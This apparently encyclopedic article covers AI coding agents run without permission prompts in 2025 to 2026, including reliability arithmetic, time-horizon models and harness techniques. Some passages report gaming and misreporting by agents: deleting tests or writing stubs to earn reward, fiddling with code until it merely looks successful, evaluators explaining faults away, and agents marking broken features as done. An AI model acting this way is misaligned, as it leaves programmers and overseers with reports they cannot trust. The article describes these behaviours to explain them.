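# Unsupervised AI coding agents, 2025 to early 2026: how reliable "YOLO mode" became

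## From suggested code to delegated tasks

An AI coding agent is a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate more text) that does programming jobs by running tools in a loop. It reads files, edits code and runs commands until it judges the job finished. During 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released such an agent for the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Programmers began handing over whole tasks that year, whereas earlier tools had suggested a few lines at a time.

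By default, these terminal agents ask for permission before most actions that could change something. Each also has a setting that turns off these requests, which programmers call "YOLO mode", from "you only live once". In *Designing agentic loops*, the software engineer Simon Willison (2025) called it "so dangerous" but also "key to getting the most productive results". Many programmers say this kind of unattended work became dependable in November and December 2025.

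### One bug, three kinds of tool

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) includes a demonstration of a small repair to "/diff", a command that shows what has changed in a project's files. The command gave an error when a filename contained special characters. One possible cause is that Git, the program most developers use to record versions of their code, puts quotation marks around unusual filenames, and "/diff" then searches for a file whose name includes the quotation marks.

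With code completion, a programmer fixing a bug reproduces the error, finds the right file among hundreds and puts her cursor on the faulty line. The tool then suggests the next few words or lines, which she accepts with a keystroke or ignores. It doesn't run the code, so she also tests the result herself.

A chat assistant can help with more of the reasoning. The programmer describes the error, pastes in the function she suspects, and gets back a corrected version with an explanation. But the model has only what she pastes, so it cannot reliably find a fault in another file. She also has to relay all information between the model and the program by copying the answer into her editor, running the tests, and pasting any new error message back into the chat.

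A developer can give an agent a one-sentence task, such as fixing "/diff" when it fails on filenames with special characters. The agent finds the code, changes it, runs the tests and uses any failures to try again. The developer returns to a finished change or a question. *Gemini CLI* (Mullen and Salva, 2025) draws the same contrast for Google's tools, between chat that gives one response to one command and an agent that plans several steps and recovers from failed attempts. Products combine completion, chat and agents. For example, the release notes of 17 December 2024 for Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, list improvements to both completion and its agent (Cursor, 2024).

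### Inside the agent loop

The model in an agent only produces text. A separate program, the harness (or scaffold), turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or running a test. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) explains how the harness of OpenAI's Codex does this. The "/diff" repair would go roughly as follows.

1. The harness reads the request and builds a prompt around it. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach), any standing notes the project's owners keep for agents, the current folder and, at the end, the programmer's sentence.
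2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request for one action. Here it asks for a command that searches the project's files for "/diff". The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model, which next asks to see the most promising file.
3. The model requests an edit that strips the quotation marks, and the harness writes it to disk.
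4. The model asks the harness to run the project's tests, small programs that feed the code known inputs and compare the results with what its authors expect.
5. One test fails. Names with accented letters still break, because Git also replaces those letters with numeric codes. The error message joins the prompt like any other output.
6. The model requests a second edit that decodes the numbers, then another run of the tests, which pass.
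7. The model replies with an ordinary message and no tool call. The harness shows the message to the programmer and stops.

Everything between her request and that final message is one turn, which can include hundreds of tool calls. If the harness requires approval, it displays a command the model has requested and waits for approval before running it. In YOLO mode, it runs the command without asking. Willison found the prompts tedious, but he also argued that an agent gets much of its power from brute force, trying things until one works, and that stopping for permission at nearly every attempt takes much of that power away.

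Long jobs strain this design because Codex resends the whole conversation with every request. If each of 100 tool calls adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the last prompt is 100,000 tokens long and the harness has sent about five million in total. That total grows with the square of the number of calls. Bolin's team reuses the computation for the unchanged beginning of each prompt, so the work of running the model grows roughly in proportion to the number of calls. But the full prompt still takes up space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. OpenAI tested the first Codex model with a window of 192,000 tokens, and this example would fill more than half of it. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues from there.

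The rule for stopping matters more for reliability. The loop ends when the model stops calling tools, so the model's own output determines when the job counts as done, and nothing in the loop independently confirms that the bug is gone. Tests come closest, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. Anthropic's *Claude Code*, a guide to good practice with the company's agent, recommended tests as a target but added precautions because passing tests can mislead. It advised users to have the agent write the tests first and confirm that they fail, then tell it not to alter them while it writes the code. It added that a separate agent can help by checking that the solution does more than satisfy those particular tests. Willison accordingly reserved the method for problems with clear success criteria, such as a failing test or a slow database query, where the agent can measure its own attempts.

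A finished job often ends in a pull request, a proposed code change that somebody reviews before it goes into the project. Anthropic's guide includes a template for fixing a reported bug, with steps for reading the report, editing and testing the code, and opening the pull request. A person can therefore catch a mistake at the approval prompts during the work or in review afterwards. YOLO mode removes the prompts but leaves the review in place, and OpenAI told Codex users at launch that it "remains essential" to check all agent-written code by hand before using it.

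### The products, December 2024 to mid-2026

The name came from Cursor, whose release of 17 December 2024 introduced a Yolo Mode that let the agent run terminal commands automatically. The same release let the agent see whether a command had succeeded and read warnings from a linter, a program that flags suspicious code. Cursor later renamed the setting auto-run mode, as a user learned after asking *Where is the YOLO mode configuration in 1.0?* on its forum.

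Anthropic dates the launch of Claude Code, as a limited research preview, to 24 February 2025. Its announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, reported that in early testing the agent had completed, in a single pass, tasks that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more, but gave no failure rate. The announcement also promised to keep the user "in the loop at every step". Anthropic's guide to good practice, published soon afterwards, nevertheless had a section headed "Safe YOLO mode". It described a setting named `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which lets the agent work without interruption until it finishes, and suggested using it for dull jobs such as clearing linter warnings, inside a container (a sealed-off environment on the computer) with no internet access. Claude Code left the preview stage on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic also released the models described in *Claude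 4*.

OpenAI has used the name Codex for several things. In 2021 Codex was a model that translated plain English into code. Codex CLI, an agent for the terminal, came out on 16 April 2025, according to OpenAI notices reproduced in Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI as an Agent* (2025). On 16 May OpenAI added a Codex that runs on its own servers. Users could start many tasks in parallel, each in its own sandbox, and read the results after 1 to 30 minutes, but they could not correct the agent while it worked. In its announcement, OpenAI distinguished delegation from pairing, in which programmer and tool work together in real time, and predicted that delegation would become the normal way to produce good code. In May 2025 its engineers mostly delegated repetitive, well-defined work such as renaming things and writing tests. At first the sandbox had no internet connection while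 the agent worked, but by 3 June users could switch one on.

Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June 2025. Gemini CLI's *Core concepts* lists three levels of approval. The default asks before any action with consequences, the middle level edits files automatically but still asks about commands, and YOLO asks about nothing. On 19 May 2026, Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* announced a successor built for several agents working together. Gemini CLI would stop serving free users and individual subscribers on 18 June, while business customers kept it.

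By 2026 most coding agents had such a switch, according to Docker's *YOLO Mode*. Docker sells container software, so it has an interest in the subject, but its order of events, with Cursor first and Claude Code second, matches the makers' own dates. The official names range from "auto-run" to flags containing "dangerously". Willison used "YOLO mode" for all of them, which is the useful sense of the term.

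### Vibe coding

People often confuse the first slang term with "vibe coding", which dates from the same months. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, coined it in a social media post on 2 February 2025. (Some accounts give 6 February, the day Willison quoted the post on his weblog, but O'Toole (2025) recorded the original timestamp in *Word*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.) Karpathy described talking to Cursor by voice, accepting every change it proposed and no longer reading the changes. He pasted error messages back without comment, and when a bug persisted, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

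Karpathy's process was more manual than an agent loop, since he still pasted error messages into the model himself. It was vibe coding because he did not look at the code. Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, defined the term as building software with a language model without reviewing the code it writes. His own rule for serious work was to commit no code that he could not explain to somebody else. If a programmer reviewed, tested and understood the code a model wrote, he considered that ordinary software development.

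The two terms therefore refer to skipping different steps. A programmer who runs an agent in YOLO mode inside a sealed container and then studies its pull request line by line is delegating professional work. Another programmer can approve every edit at the prompt without understanding any of them. Willison called the professional version "vibe engineering" in October 2025 and later settled on "agentic engineering".

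He did not manage to keep the two apart in his own work. In May 2026, Willison (2026) admitted in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* that he had stopped reviewing every line, even in production software, because the agent kept getting simple jobs right. He compared this to relying on another team's image-resizing service without reading its source code. The comparison troubled him because an agent, unlike a human team, has no reputation to lose. He also worried that every unchecked success made him more likely to trust the agent at the wrong moment.

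### Karpathy's claim about December 2025

A year after the vibe coding post, Karpathy wrote that programming had changed abruptly in the last two months: "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Willison (2026) reproduced the passage on 26 February. Karpathy allowed for "a number of asterisks", but he thought the newer models produced better work, stayed on task for longer and persisted through large tasks. *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, published by The Decoder, relayed his example. He had asked in plain English for a dashboard to analyse video, and the agent worked for 30 minutes, solved the problems it ran into and delivered the dashboard. He said the same job would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

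The claim raises three questions that need different evidence: whether agents improved, whether they improved suddenly, and whether they became reliable enough to leave alone. Giving the same tasks to older and newer agents can answer the first. The second requires dating the improvements, because steady progress would feel much like a sudden jump in December to a programmer whose usual tasks began to succeed that month. A story like the dashboard helps least with the third, because it describes one successful run and doesn't count the failures. That answer also depends on the job. A fault in a weekend dashboard takes up an evening of its owner's time, while a fault in a payment system that nobody reviewed can lose other people's money.

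## How reliable an agent must be before delegation pays

A coding agent can get nearly every step right and still fail most long jobs. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the job. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes a 100-step job 37% of the time, and its chance of finishing drops below 50% once a job reaches 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, it finishes the 100-step job 90% of the time.

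Small gains in per-step accuracy let an agent complete much longer jobs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s as ln(s)/ln(p), where p is its accuracy on each step. For a 50% success rate, raising p from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length from 69 steps to 138, though the same gain would look trivial on a test of single steps.

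The researchers also tested whether p, the accuracy per step, stays constant. They gave models a list pairing common words with numbers, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. Most models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test fell below 50% within 15 steps. Accuracy per step dropped as the conversation grew, and dropped further when the researchers planted wrong answers in the history, so one error made the next more likely. Earlier errors did not have this effect on Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer. Constant accuracy is therefore a poor assumption for models that answer directly, but a better one for the reasoning models behind recent agents.

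### What repair changes

The formula pⁿ assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail, but agents can fix some of their own mistakes, as in the "/diff" example, where a failed test led to a second edit. If an agent repairs 90% of its errors, a 1% error rate per step is effectively 0.1%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. The table keeps the error rate at 1% per step and varies only the share of errors the agent repairs.

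| Errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 500 steps | Steps at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 50% | 61% | 8% | 138 |
| 80% | 82% | 37% | 346 |
| 90% | 90% | 61% | 693 |
| 95% | 95% | 78% | 1,386 |

If an agent corrects 90% of its errors instead of 80%, half as many remain, and it can finish jobs twice as long with a 50% chance of success. A programmer whose jobs take about 500 steps would see the agent go from failing most of them to completing most of them. She might reasonably call that a sudden change, even if the agent's self-correction had improved a little every month. Karpathy's account of December 2025 is therefore compatible with gradual progress, though this arithmetic can't show that better self-correction was the cause.

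Most direct measurements of how often agents repair their own errors come from agents that operate websites and office programs with a mouse and keyboard. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 recorded runs and found that the agents recovered unaided from 725 of 1,403 errors. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. The newer model also made about one error per run, compared with two for the older model, so unrepaired errors fell by two-thirds, from 1.05 per run to 0.35.

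Neither model came near 90%, partly because many mistakes produce no error message. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studied computer-use agents on long jobs that spanned several applications. Bad decisions went undetected for a median of 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the last step. When six models took over runs that had already gone wrong, with no hint that anything was wrong, they detected a problem in only 20% to 38% of cases.

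*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them working on research questions. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistaken belief appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The sample contained only failures, so it can't be used to calculate a repair rate, but it suggests that better use of existing evidence could raise that rate.

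*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that agents do not make more mistakes on long tasks than on short ones, and that long runs fail because the agent rarely catches its first mistake. Experiments by Sinha and colleagues suggest that the error rate also rises on long tasks, at least in models that don't reason first. In either case, long runs would fail less often if agents repaired more of their mistakes.

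Coding agents have an advantage in correcting their errors because a compiler or test suite can check their work within seconds. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, found the evidence for self-correction more encouraging when models had an outside check than when they relied on their own judgement. It also described a comparison in which GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% of its own errors unaided while the strongest of three models fixed only 16.7%, so a more capable model is not necessarily better at repairing its mistakes. However, compilers and test suites don't reveal whether the agent has misunderstood what the programmer wanted.

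Agents also sometimes undo their own repairs. *SecondChance* (2026) tested recovery on three sets of tool-use tasks and found that 18 of 168 runs that had corrected an error with the help of a plan later reversed the correction. If an agent repairs 90% of its errors but later undoes a tenth of those repairs, only 81% of the errors stay fixed, and its chance of finishing 100 steps is 83% instead of 90%. Counting failed attempts, each complete recovery took 21 model calls with GPT-6.1-sol and 415 with the much older Llama-3.3-70B.

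### A half-life for agents

Steps are an awkward unit, because one agent may need 50 tool calls for a job that takes another 500. The philosopher Toby Ord used the time a skilled person would need instead. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, reanalysed results from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. This is a constant-hazard model, and it gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

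2^(−t/T)

where T is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR calls T the 50% time horizon. It describes how much human work a job contains and does not measure how long an agent can run alone, as METR (2026) stressed in a note on the measure's limits.

T, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, works like a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task of length T has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long. It reaches 80% success only on tasks of 0.32T or less, and 99% only on tasks of 0.0145T or less. If T is four hours, those limits are 77 minutes and three and a half minutes. In METR's data at the time, T doubled every seven months. Ord calculated that, at that pace, agents would reach 99% success on tasks of any given length about four years after they first reached 50%.

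The model makes the strong assumption that a task behaves like a chain of parts, all of which must succeed, with the same risk of failure in each minute the task would take a human and no recovery from earlier mistakes. Ord took the model's fit as a sign that the agents of early 2025 were poor at recovery, but he never claimed that the assumption was exactly true. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. The ratio of those lengths is 0.25, where the formula gives 0.32. Human results departed from the formula more clearly. About half of people succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but more than 20% succeeded on tasks of that length.

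In January, Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number k for how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is lower. He estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people, which would mean that both become less likely to fail once they get through the early part of a task, with a steeper drop for people. The result persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* on 4 February that agents probably did not have a constant half-life after all. With k at 0.6 and T still at four hours, success on an eight-hour task rises from 25% to 35%, but the 99% length falls from three and a half minutes to about 12 seconds.

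The data may not support that reading either. Suppose a benchmark contains equal numbers of two kinds of task, and that in each hour agents fail half of the remaining attempts at one kind and a tenth at the other. They would fail 30% of all attempts in the first hour, 24% of the remainder in the second and 19% in the third. The overall failure rate would fall only because attempts at the harder tasks end sooner, even though the rate for each kind of task stays constant. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates plotted against task length cannot rule it out, or even rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, however precisely METR measures them.

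Zhao also tested whether the start of a long task is as easy as a short task, using chains of simple arithmetic in which a 48-step chain began with the same 24 steps as a 24-step chain. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These were not coding tasks, but a coding agent's record on one-hour jobs may likewise overstate how well it will do in the first hour of an eight-hour job.

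The choice of curve matters less at moderate success rates than at 99%. METR (2026) reported in March that reasonable alternatives to its own curve lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. At 99%, Ord noted, the Weibull curve gives a task length one-twentieth of that from METR's curve, and he called the true figure "deeply uncertain". METR estimated that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with almost no grading errors. The half-life formula is therefore a rough guide to jobs that an agent completes perhaps half or three-quarters of the time, but nobody has the data to say which jobs it completes 99% of the time.

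### When delegation pays

How reliable an agent must be before delegation is worthwhile depends on how much time the programmer would spend on the task with the agent and without it. The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers.

Suppose a job would take her H hours. To delegate it, she spends s hours describing the task and v hours reviewing the result. There is a probability d that the agent fails and she notices. She then spends c hours clearing up and H hours doing the job herself. There is also a probability u that the agent fails and she does not notice, which later costs L hours. Delegation saves time on average when

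s + v + d(H + c) + uL < H

Suppose a four-hour job takes 15 minutes to describe, 30 minutes to review and 15 minutes to clear up after a failure. If she notices every failure (u = 0), delegation saves her time on average as long as the agent succeeds more than about 24% of the time. The threshold is this low because she spends only 45 minutes describing and reviewing each attempt, while each success spares her four hours of work.

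A small rise in unnoticed failures can make delegation slower than doing the job by hand. Suppose d is 20% and each unnoticed failure adds 40 hours of work, perhaps because a bug corrupts customer records before anybody finds it. With u at 5%, delegation takes 3.6 hours on average and still saves time. With u at 10%, it takes 5.6 hours, which is longer than doing the job by hand, even though the agent succeeds 70% of the time. That is almost three times the success rate that was enough when she noticed every failure.

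Short jobs need a higher success rate for a different reason, because describing and reviewing the work take up more of the time that delegation could save. For a 30-minute job that takes 6 minutes to describe and 12 to review, those two steps take 18 of the 30 minutes. If clearing up a failure takes another 6, the agent must succeed 67% of the time even if she notices every failure. When u is zero, the required rate is (s + v + c)/(H + c), which falls as the overhead shrinks relative to the job.

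The half-life formula converts these rates into a minimum T of about 1.9 hours for the four-hour job and 51 minutes for the half-hour job. An agent can be worth using on a job twice as long as its 50% horizon, provided that review is quick and catches every failure. The next table shows the four-hour job without that condition. In its last two rows, the programmer skips review, which saves her half an hour but leaves every failure unnoticed.

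| Review | Cost of an unnoticed failure | Success needed | T needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every failure | Any | 24% | 1.9 hours |
| Misses 1 failure in 20 | 40 hours | 46% | 3.6 hours |
| Misses 1 failure in 5 | 40 hours | 71% | 8.3 hours |
| None | 40 hours | 91% | 28 hours |
| None | 400 hours | 99% | 294 hours |

The last value of T is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it depends on the part of the curve that nobody has measured well. The general pattern does not depend on that value. The success rate an agent needs varies with who checks the work and what an undetected bug would cost, so the same agent on the same four-hour job may need to succeed a quarter of the time or almost always.

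Under the same rule, if answering approval prompts takes an hour of the programmer's attention during the four-hour job, the required success rate rises from 24% to 47%. YOLO mode saves that hour, so it is worthwhile if the damage the prompts would have prevented is, on average, worth less than an hour of the programmer's time. That is plausible for a test project in a sealed container, but much less so for an agent with access to a live database.

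The rule makes delegation look worse than it is by assuming that the programmer's own work has no hidden faults, and by ignoring both what she can salvage from a failed attempt and the option of asking the agent to try again. On the other hand, half an hour may be too little to review four hours' worth of unfamiliar code, and a programmer who reviews in a hurry will miss more. She also has to know roughly what d and u are, and u is hard to learn because it concerns failures that nobody noticed.

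Because of break-even points, programmers' habits can also change abruptly even when agents improve slowly. If an agent's success rate on half-hour jobs rises from 60% to 70% over several months, it passes the 67% break-even point, and a programmer who had been doing all such jobs herself then has reason to delegate all of them.

### Agents with the same average

Two agents with the same average success rate can need very different supervision. Suppose one always solves the same eight tasks out of ten and never solves the other two, while another solves each of the ten in 80% of attempts. A programmer can learn which tasks not to give the first agent. She has to check all of the second agent's work, but when she finds a failure, a fresh attempt will probably succeed.

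Running an agent several times on each task shows whether its failures are spread evenly or concentrated in certain tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a result for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on simulated customer-service tasks. It succeeded on 61% of single attempts, but succeeded eight times out of eight on only 25% of tasks. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded all eight times on only about 2% of them. The model must have handled some tasks dependably and others hardly at all, so its average didn't describe its reliability on either group.

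*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader set of measures. The Princeton team divided reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times, and then varied the wording of the instructions, the format of the data and the behaviour of the tools. The tasks came from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench, which simulates a customer-service desk.

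The consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on a task. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. In the example above, the agent that always fails the same two tasks scores 1 and the other scores 0.36. Consistency remained low across all 15 models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can approach a problem in more ways and does not always use the same one.

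The models coped well with simulated tool failures, but many did noticeably worse when the researchers rephrased an instruction. A programmer working with an agent this sensitive to wording has to either spend longer on the description, which raises s in the delegation rule, or accept more failures.

Predictability can reduce the work of reviewing, but only if the agent is more confident in its good work than in its bad work. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every job is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a reviewer decide which jobs to check. Rabanser and colleagues measured this ability to tell good work from bad, called discrimination, separately from calibration. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older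 ones.

Overall, the team found only small gains in reliability over 24 months, moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both released in the last weeks of 2025, so the result is evidence against a general leap in dependability at that time. It is weaker evidence about coding, because neither benchmark consists of programming jobs with tests the agent can run, and the researchers used only one harness for each. They also weighted the components of their overall score equally, which they acknowledged was a matter of judgement.

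They kept safety out of that score because an average can hide a rare disaster. Recent models broke the customer-service rules less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. The delegation rule can also hide a rare disaster, because it multiplies u by L. A 5% chance of losing 40 hours and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 20,000 hours both come to two hours per job, but a small company could absorb many 40-hour losses and might not survive a single loss of 20,000 hours.

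For that kind of failure, limiting what the agent can access helps more than raising its success rate. It also matters whether a person reviews the agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues credited human review for the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. They argued that an agent with a 90% success rate could be useful to somebody who checks its work but unacceptable on its own if nobody can predict which tasks it will fail.

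## What let agents stay on course for longer

An agent can work longer without help if it makes fewer mistakes per step or repairs more of the ones it makes. During 2025 developers worked on both by training models on coding tasks and adding checks, notes and restarts to the harness. These efforts overlapped because companies increasingly trained their models for the harnesses they sold.

### Training on code that tests can check

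A language model first learns by predicting text, which teaches it what code looks like but not whether a particular program works. Reinforcement learning can teach it more about which programs work. The developer gives the model a programming task in a sandbox, lets it make several attempts and tests each result. An attempt that passes earns a reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make the choices in that attempt more likely.

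Suppose the model tries to fix a bug eight times and two attempts pass. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each result, so each pass scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes everything the model did in a passing attempt somewhat more likely, including rereading an error message or undoing a bad edit. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The useful tasks are therefore near the limit of the model's ability, and the developer needs harder ones as the model improves.

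When OpenAI launched Codex in May 2025, it said it had trained the model this way, using reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to teach it to run tests repeatedly until they passed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) lists creating pull requests, reviewing code and building user interfaces among the training tasks for a later model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published enough detail to show how much of the year's improvement came from this training.

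The method rewards passing the tests, even if the code doesn't do what the programmer wanted. A model might delete a failing test or write a stub, a placeholder that returns the expected answer without doing the work. If the tests don't catch this, the model earns the same reward as for a real repair, and training makes it more likely to do the same again. Researchers call this reward hacking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks especially prone to them. The announcement gave no starting rate, so the drop could have been from 40% to 14% or from 4% to 1.4%.

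Training models to pass tests can also discourage them from asking questions. If nobody answers questions during training and only a passing test earns a reward, guessing works better than asking. One LessWrong user, commenting on *tdko's shortform*, had the impression that when a task rested on a mistaken assumption, GPT-5 kept changing the code until the result looked vaguely like success, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally stopped and asked.

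### Tests, compilers and browsers

An agent can use the same kinds of checks while it works. A compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, rejects some faulty code and usually reports the line at fault. Tests catch errors in what the program does. Willison gave the example of upgrading the outside packages a project depends on. If the project has good tests, an agent can install new versions, see what breaks and make small repairs.

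The agent can also write the tests, but then one misunderstanding can affect both the tests and the code. OpenAI's *Building an AI-Native Engineering Team* suggested having the model write tests in a separate session from the feature, and told engineers to look for stubs and shortcuts in the tests.

An agent can check more of a program with buttons and menus by operating it in a browser. In a 2026 post on harness design, an Anthropic engineer described giving Claude Opus 4.5 a one-sentence request for a program that makes simple video games. Working alone, the model produced a tidy-looking application, but the game characters did not respond to the controls. The code connecting the characters to the running game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed where.

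The engineer then gave the same request to a team of three agents. A planner expanded the sentence into a specification with 16 features, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator clicked through the running program in a browser and reported faults. Before each round of work, the generator and evaluator agreed on criteria for finishing it, with 27 for the level editor's round alone. The team produced a playable game, though the character sank into a platform and a wall blocked the way through the level. The run cost more than 20 times as much as the solo run. The comparison used only one pair of runs, judged by the person who had built the harness.

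The engineer used a separate evaluator because agents tended to praise their own work, even when it was plainly mediocre. At first the evaluator was also too lenient. It found real faults, then explained them away and approved the work, so the engineer had to revise its instructions several times. In a later test, the evaluator found that a music program's record button lit up without recording anything. But it was less useful for judging the music, because Claude cannot hear.

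### Compaction

Even an agent that checks its work well will eventually fill its context window. Compaction replaces the older conversation with a summary so that the agent can continue. Isabella He's *Context engineering* (2026), a tutorial for Anthropic's developers, demonstrates this with an agent that compared research on ageing in different animals. When the prompt passed a set length, the software had the model summarise its progress, its findings and the remaining work, then dropped the earlier messages.

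The agent had read eight documents totalling about 329,000 tokens, and the summary was about 2,800 tokens long. The tutorial checked the summary for six details. The summary kept three facts central to the task but lost three figures from appendix tables. The check was lenient, since it counted a fact as preserved if a number such as "18" appeared anywhere in the text. The agent then finished without rereading the documents, so it could no longer use the missing figures.

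A coding agent can lose an instruction the same way. If a programmer's first message forbids changing a database's format and the summary omits that rule, the agent has no reason to look for it. Repeated compaction increases the risk. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a particular detail, the detail has about a 35% chance of surviving ten summaries.

Developers can reduce the loss by telling the model what to preserve, such as variable names and technical decisions. They can also delay compaction by clearing old tool results, such as the text of files the agent has already read. The prompt still records which files the agent opened, so the agent can reopen them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes another safeguard, a complete log kept outside the context window. The harness can retrieve earlier events from this log, but the agent still has to recognise that it needs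 them.

Compaction also failed to fix Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up its work too early when, by its own estimate, its context window was nearly full. Anthropic's engineers called this "context anxiety". They got better results by starting a new agent with an empty window and giving it written notes on the state of the job.

### Plans and progress notes

Notes in a file survive both compaction and the start of a new session. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published on 26 November 2025, explained why the company's engineers relied on them. They had asked Opus 4.5 to build a copy of the claude.ai website, running it in a loop across several context windows, with compaction. The agent often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with features half finished. In the next session, it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, the agent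 might start a new session, see that much of the site already worked, and declare the job done.

The engineers changed the routine as follows.

1. The first session writes a script that starts the application, a progress log and a list of more than 200 features. It marks every feature as failing.
2. Each later session reads the log and the project's Git history to find out where the work stands.
3. It works on one feature, tests it and updates the list.
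4. Before ending, it records what it did and leaves the code in good order for the next session.

The team also stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than an ordinary text document, according to a conference summary by AI Engineer (2026).

The list helps the agent decide when to stop, because a website with 60 features marked as failing is hard to mistake for a finished one. But the agent that writes the code also updates the marks, so it can still record a broken feature as working. A mistake in the plan can also spread to everything built on it, which is why the engineer behind the game-maker experiment told the planner to describe the product and leave the detailed technical choices to the generator.

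Agents can also follow a plan too closely. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a run in which Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it instead of going back. Claude Code's updated plan mode, released with Opus 4.5, addressed a different risk, that the agent would spend hours building on a misunderstanding. It first asked the user questions, then wrote a plan that the user could edit.

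### Subagents

A lead agent can also save space in its context window by giving part of a job to a subagent, which has its own. The Daily Compress' *Effective Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's advice, reports that a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens but often returns only 1,000 to 2,000. If five subagents each read 40,000 tokens of code and return 1,500, the lead agent receives 7,500 tokens instead of 200,000.

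Spotify's engineers had worried about running out of context on complex changes, according to the company's *Background Coding Agents* (2025). When they adopted Claude Code, they credited its handling of to-do lists and subagents. By November 2025 they had used it for about 50 migrations, which move code to a new version or system.

The main agent sees only the subagent's report, so it may not learn that the subagent overlooked a file. Subagents that write code in parallel can also make incompatible choices, such as two names for the same database field. Dividing up a search is safer, because a missed result leaves the code unchanged. According to METR, Claude Code's main agent can start subagents to search a codebase or plan its next steps.

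### Restart loops

If an agent stops before the job is done, the harness can start it again. The programmer Geoffrey Huntley popularised a method he called Ralph, after the *Simpsons* character. In *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, he reduced it to one line of code that gives Claude Code the same instruction file again whenever a session ends. Each session starts with an empty context window and finds the earlier work in the project's files. Huntley acknowledged that the method had defects but thought better instructions could fix them. Willison reported in *I ran Claude in a loop for three months* that Huntley had built a programming language by running Claude in a loop.

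Anthropic later offered an official version as an add-on for Claude Code, described in its *Ralph Loop*. When the agent tries to finish, the add-on blocks the exit and sends the original request again. The user can set a maximum number of rounds and a phrase, such as "DONE", that the agent uses to declare the work complete.

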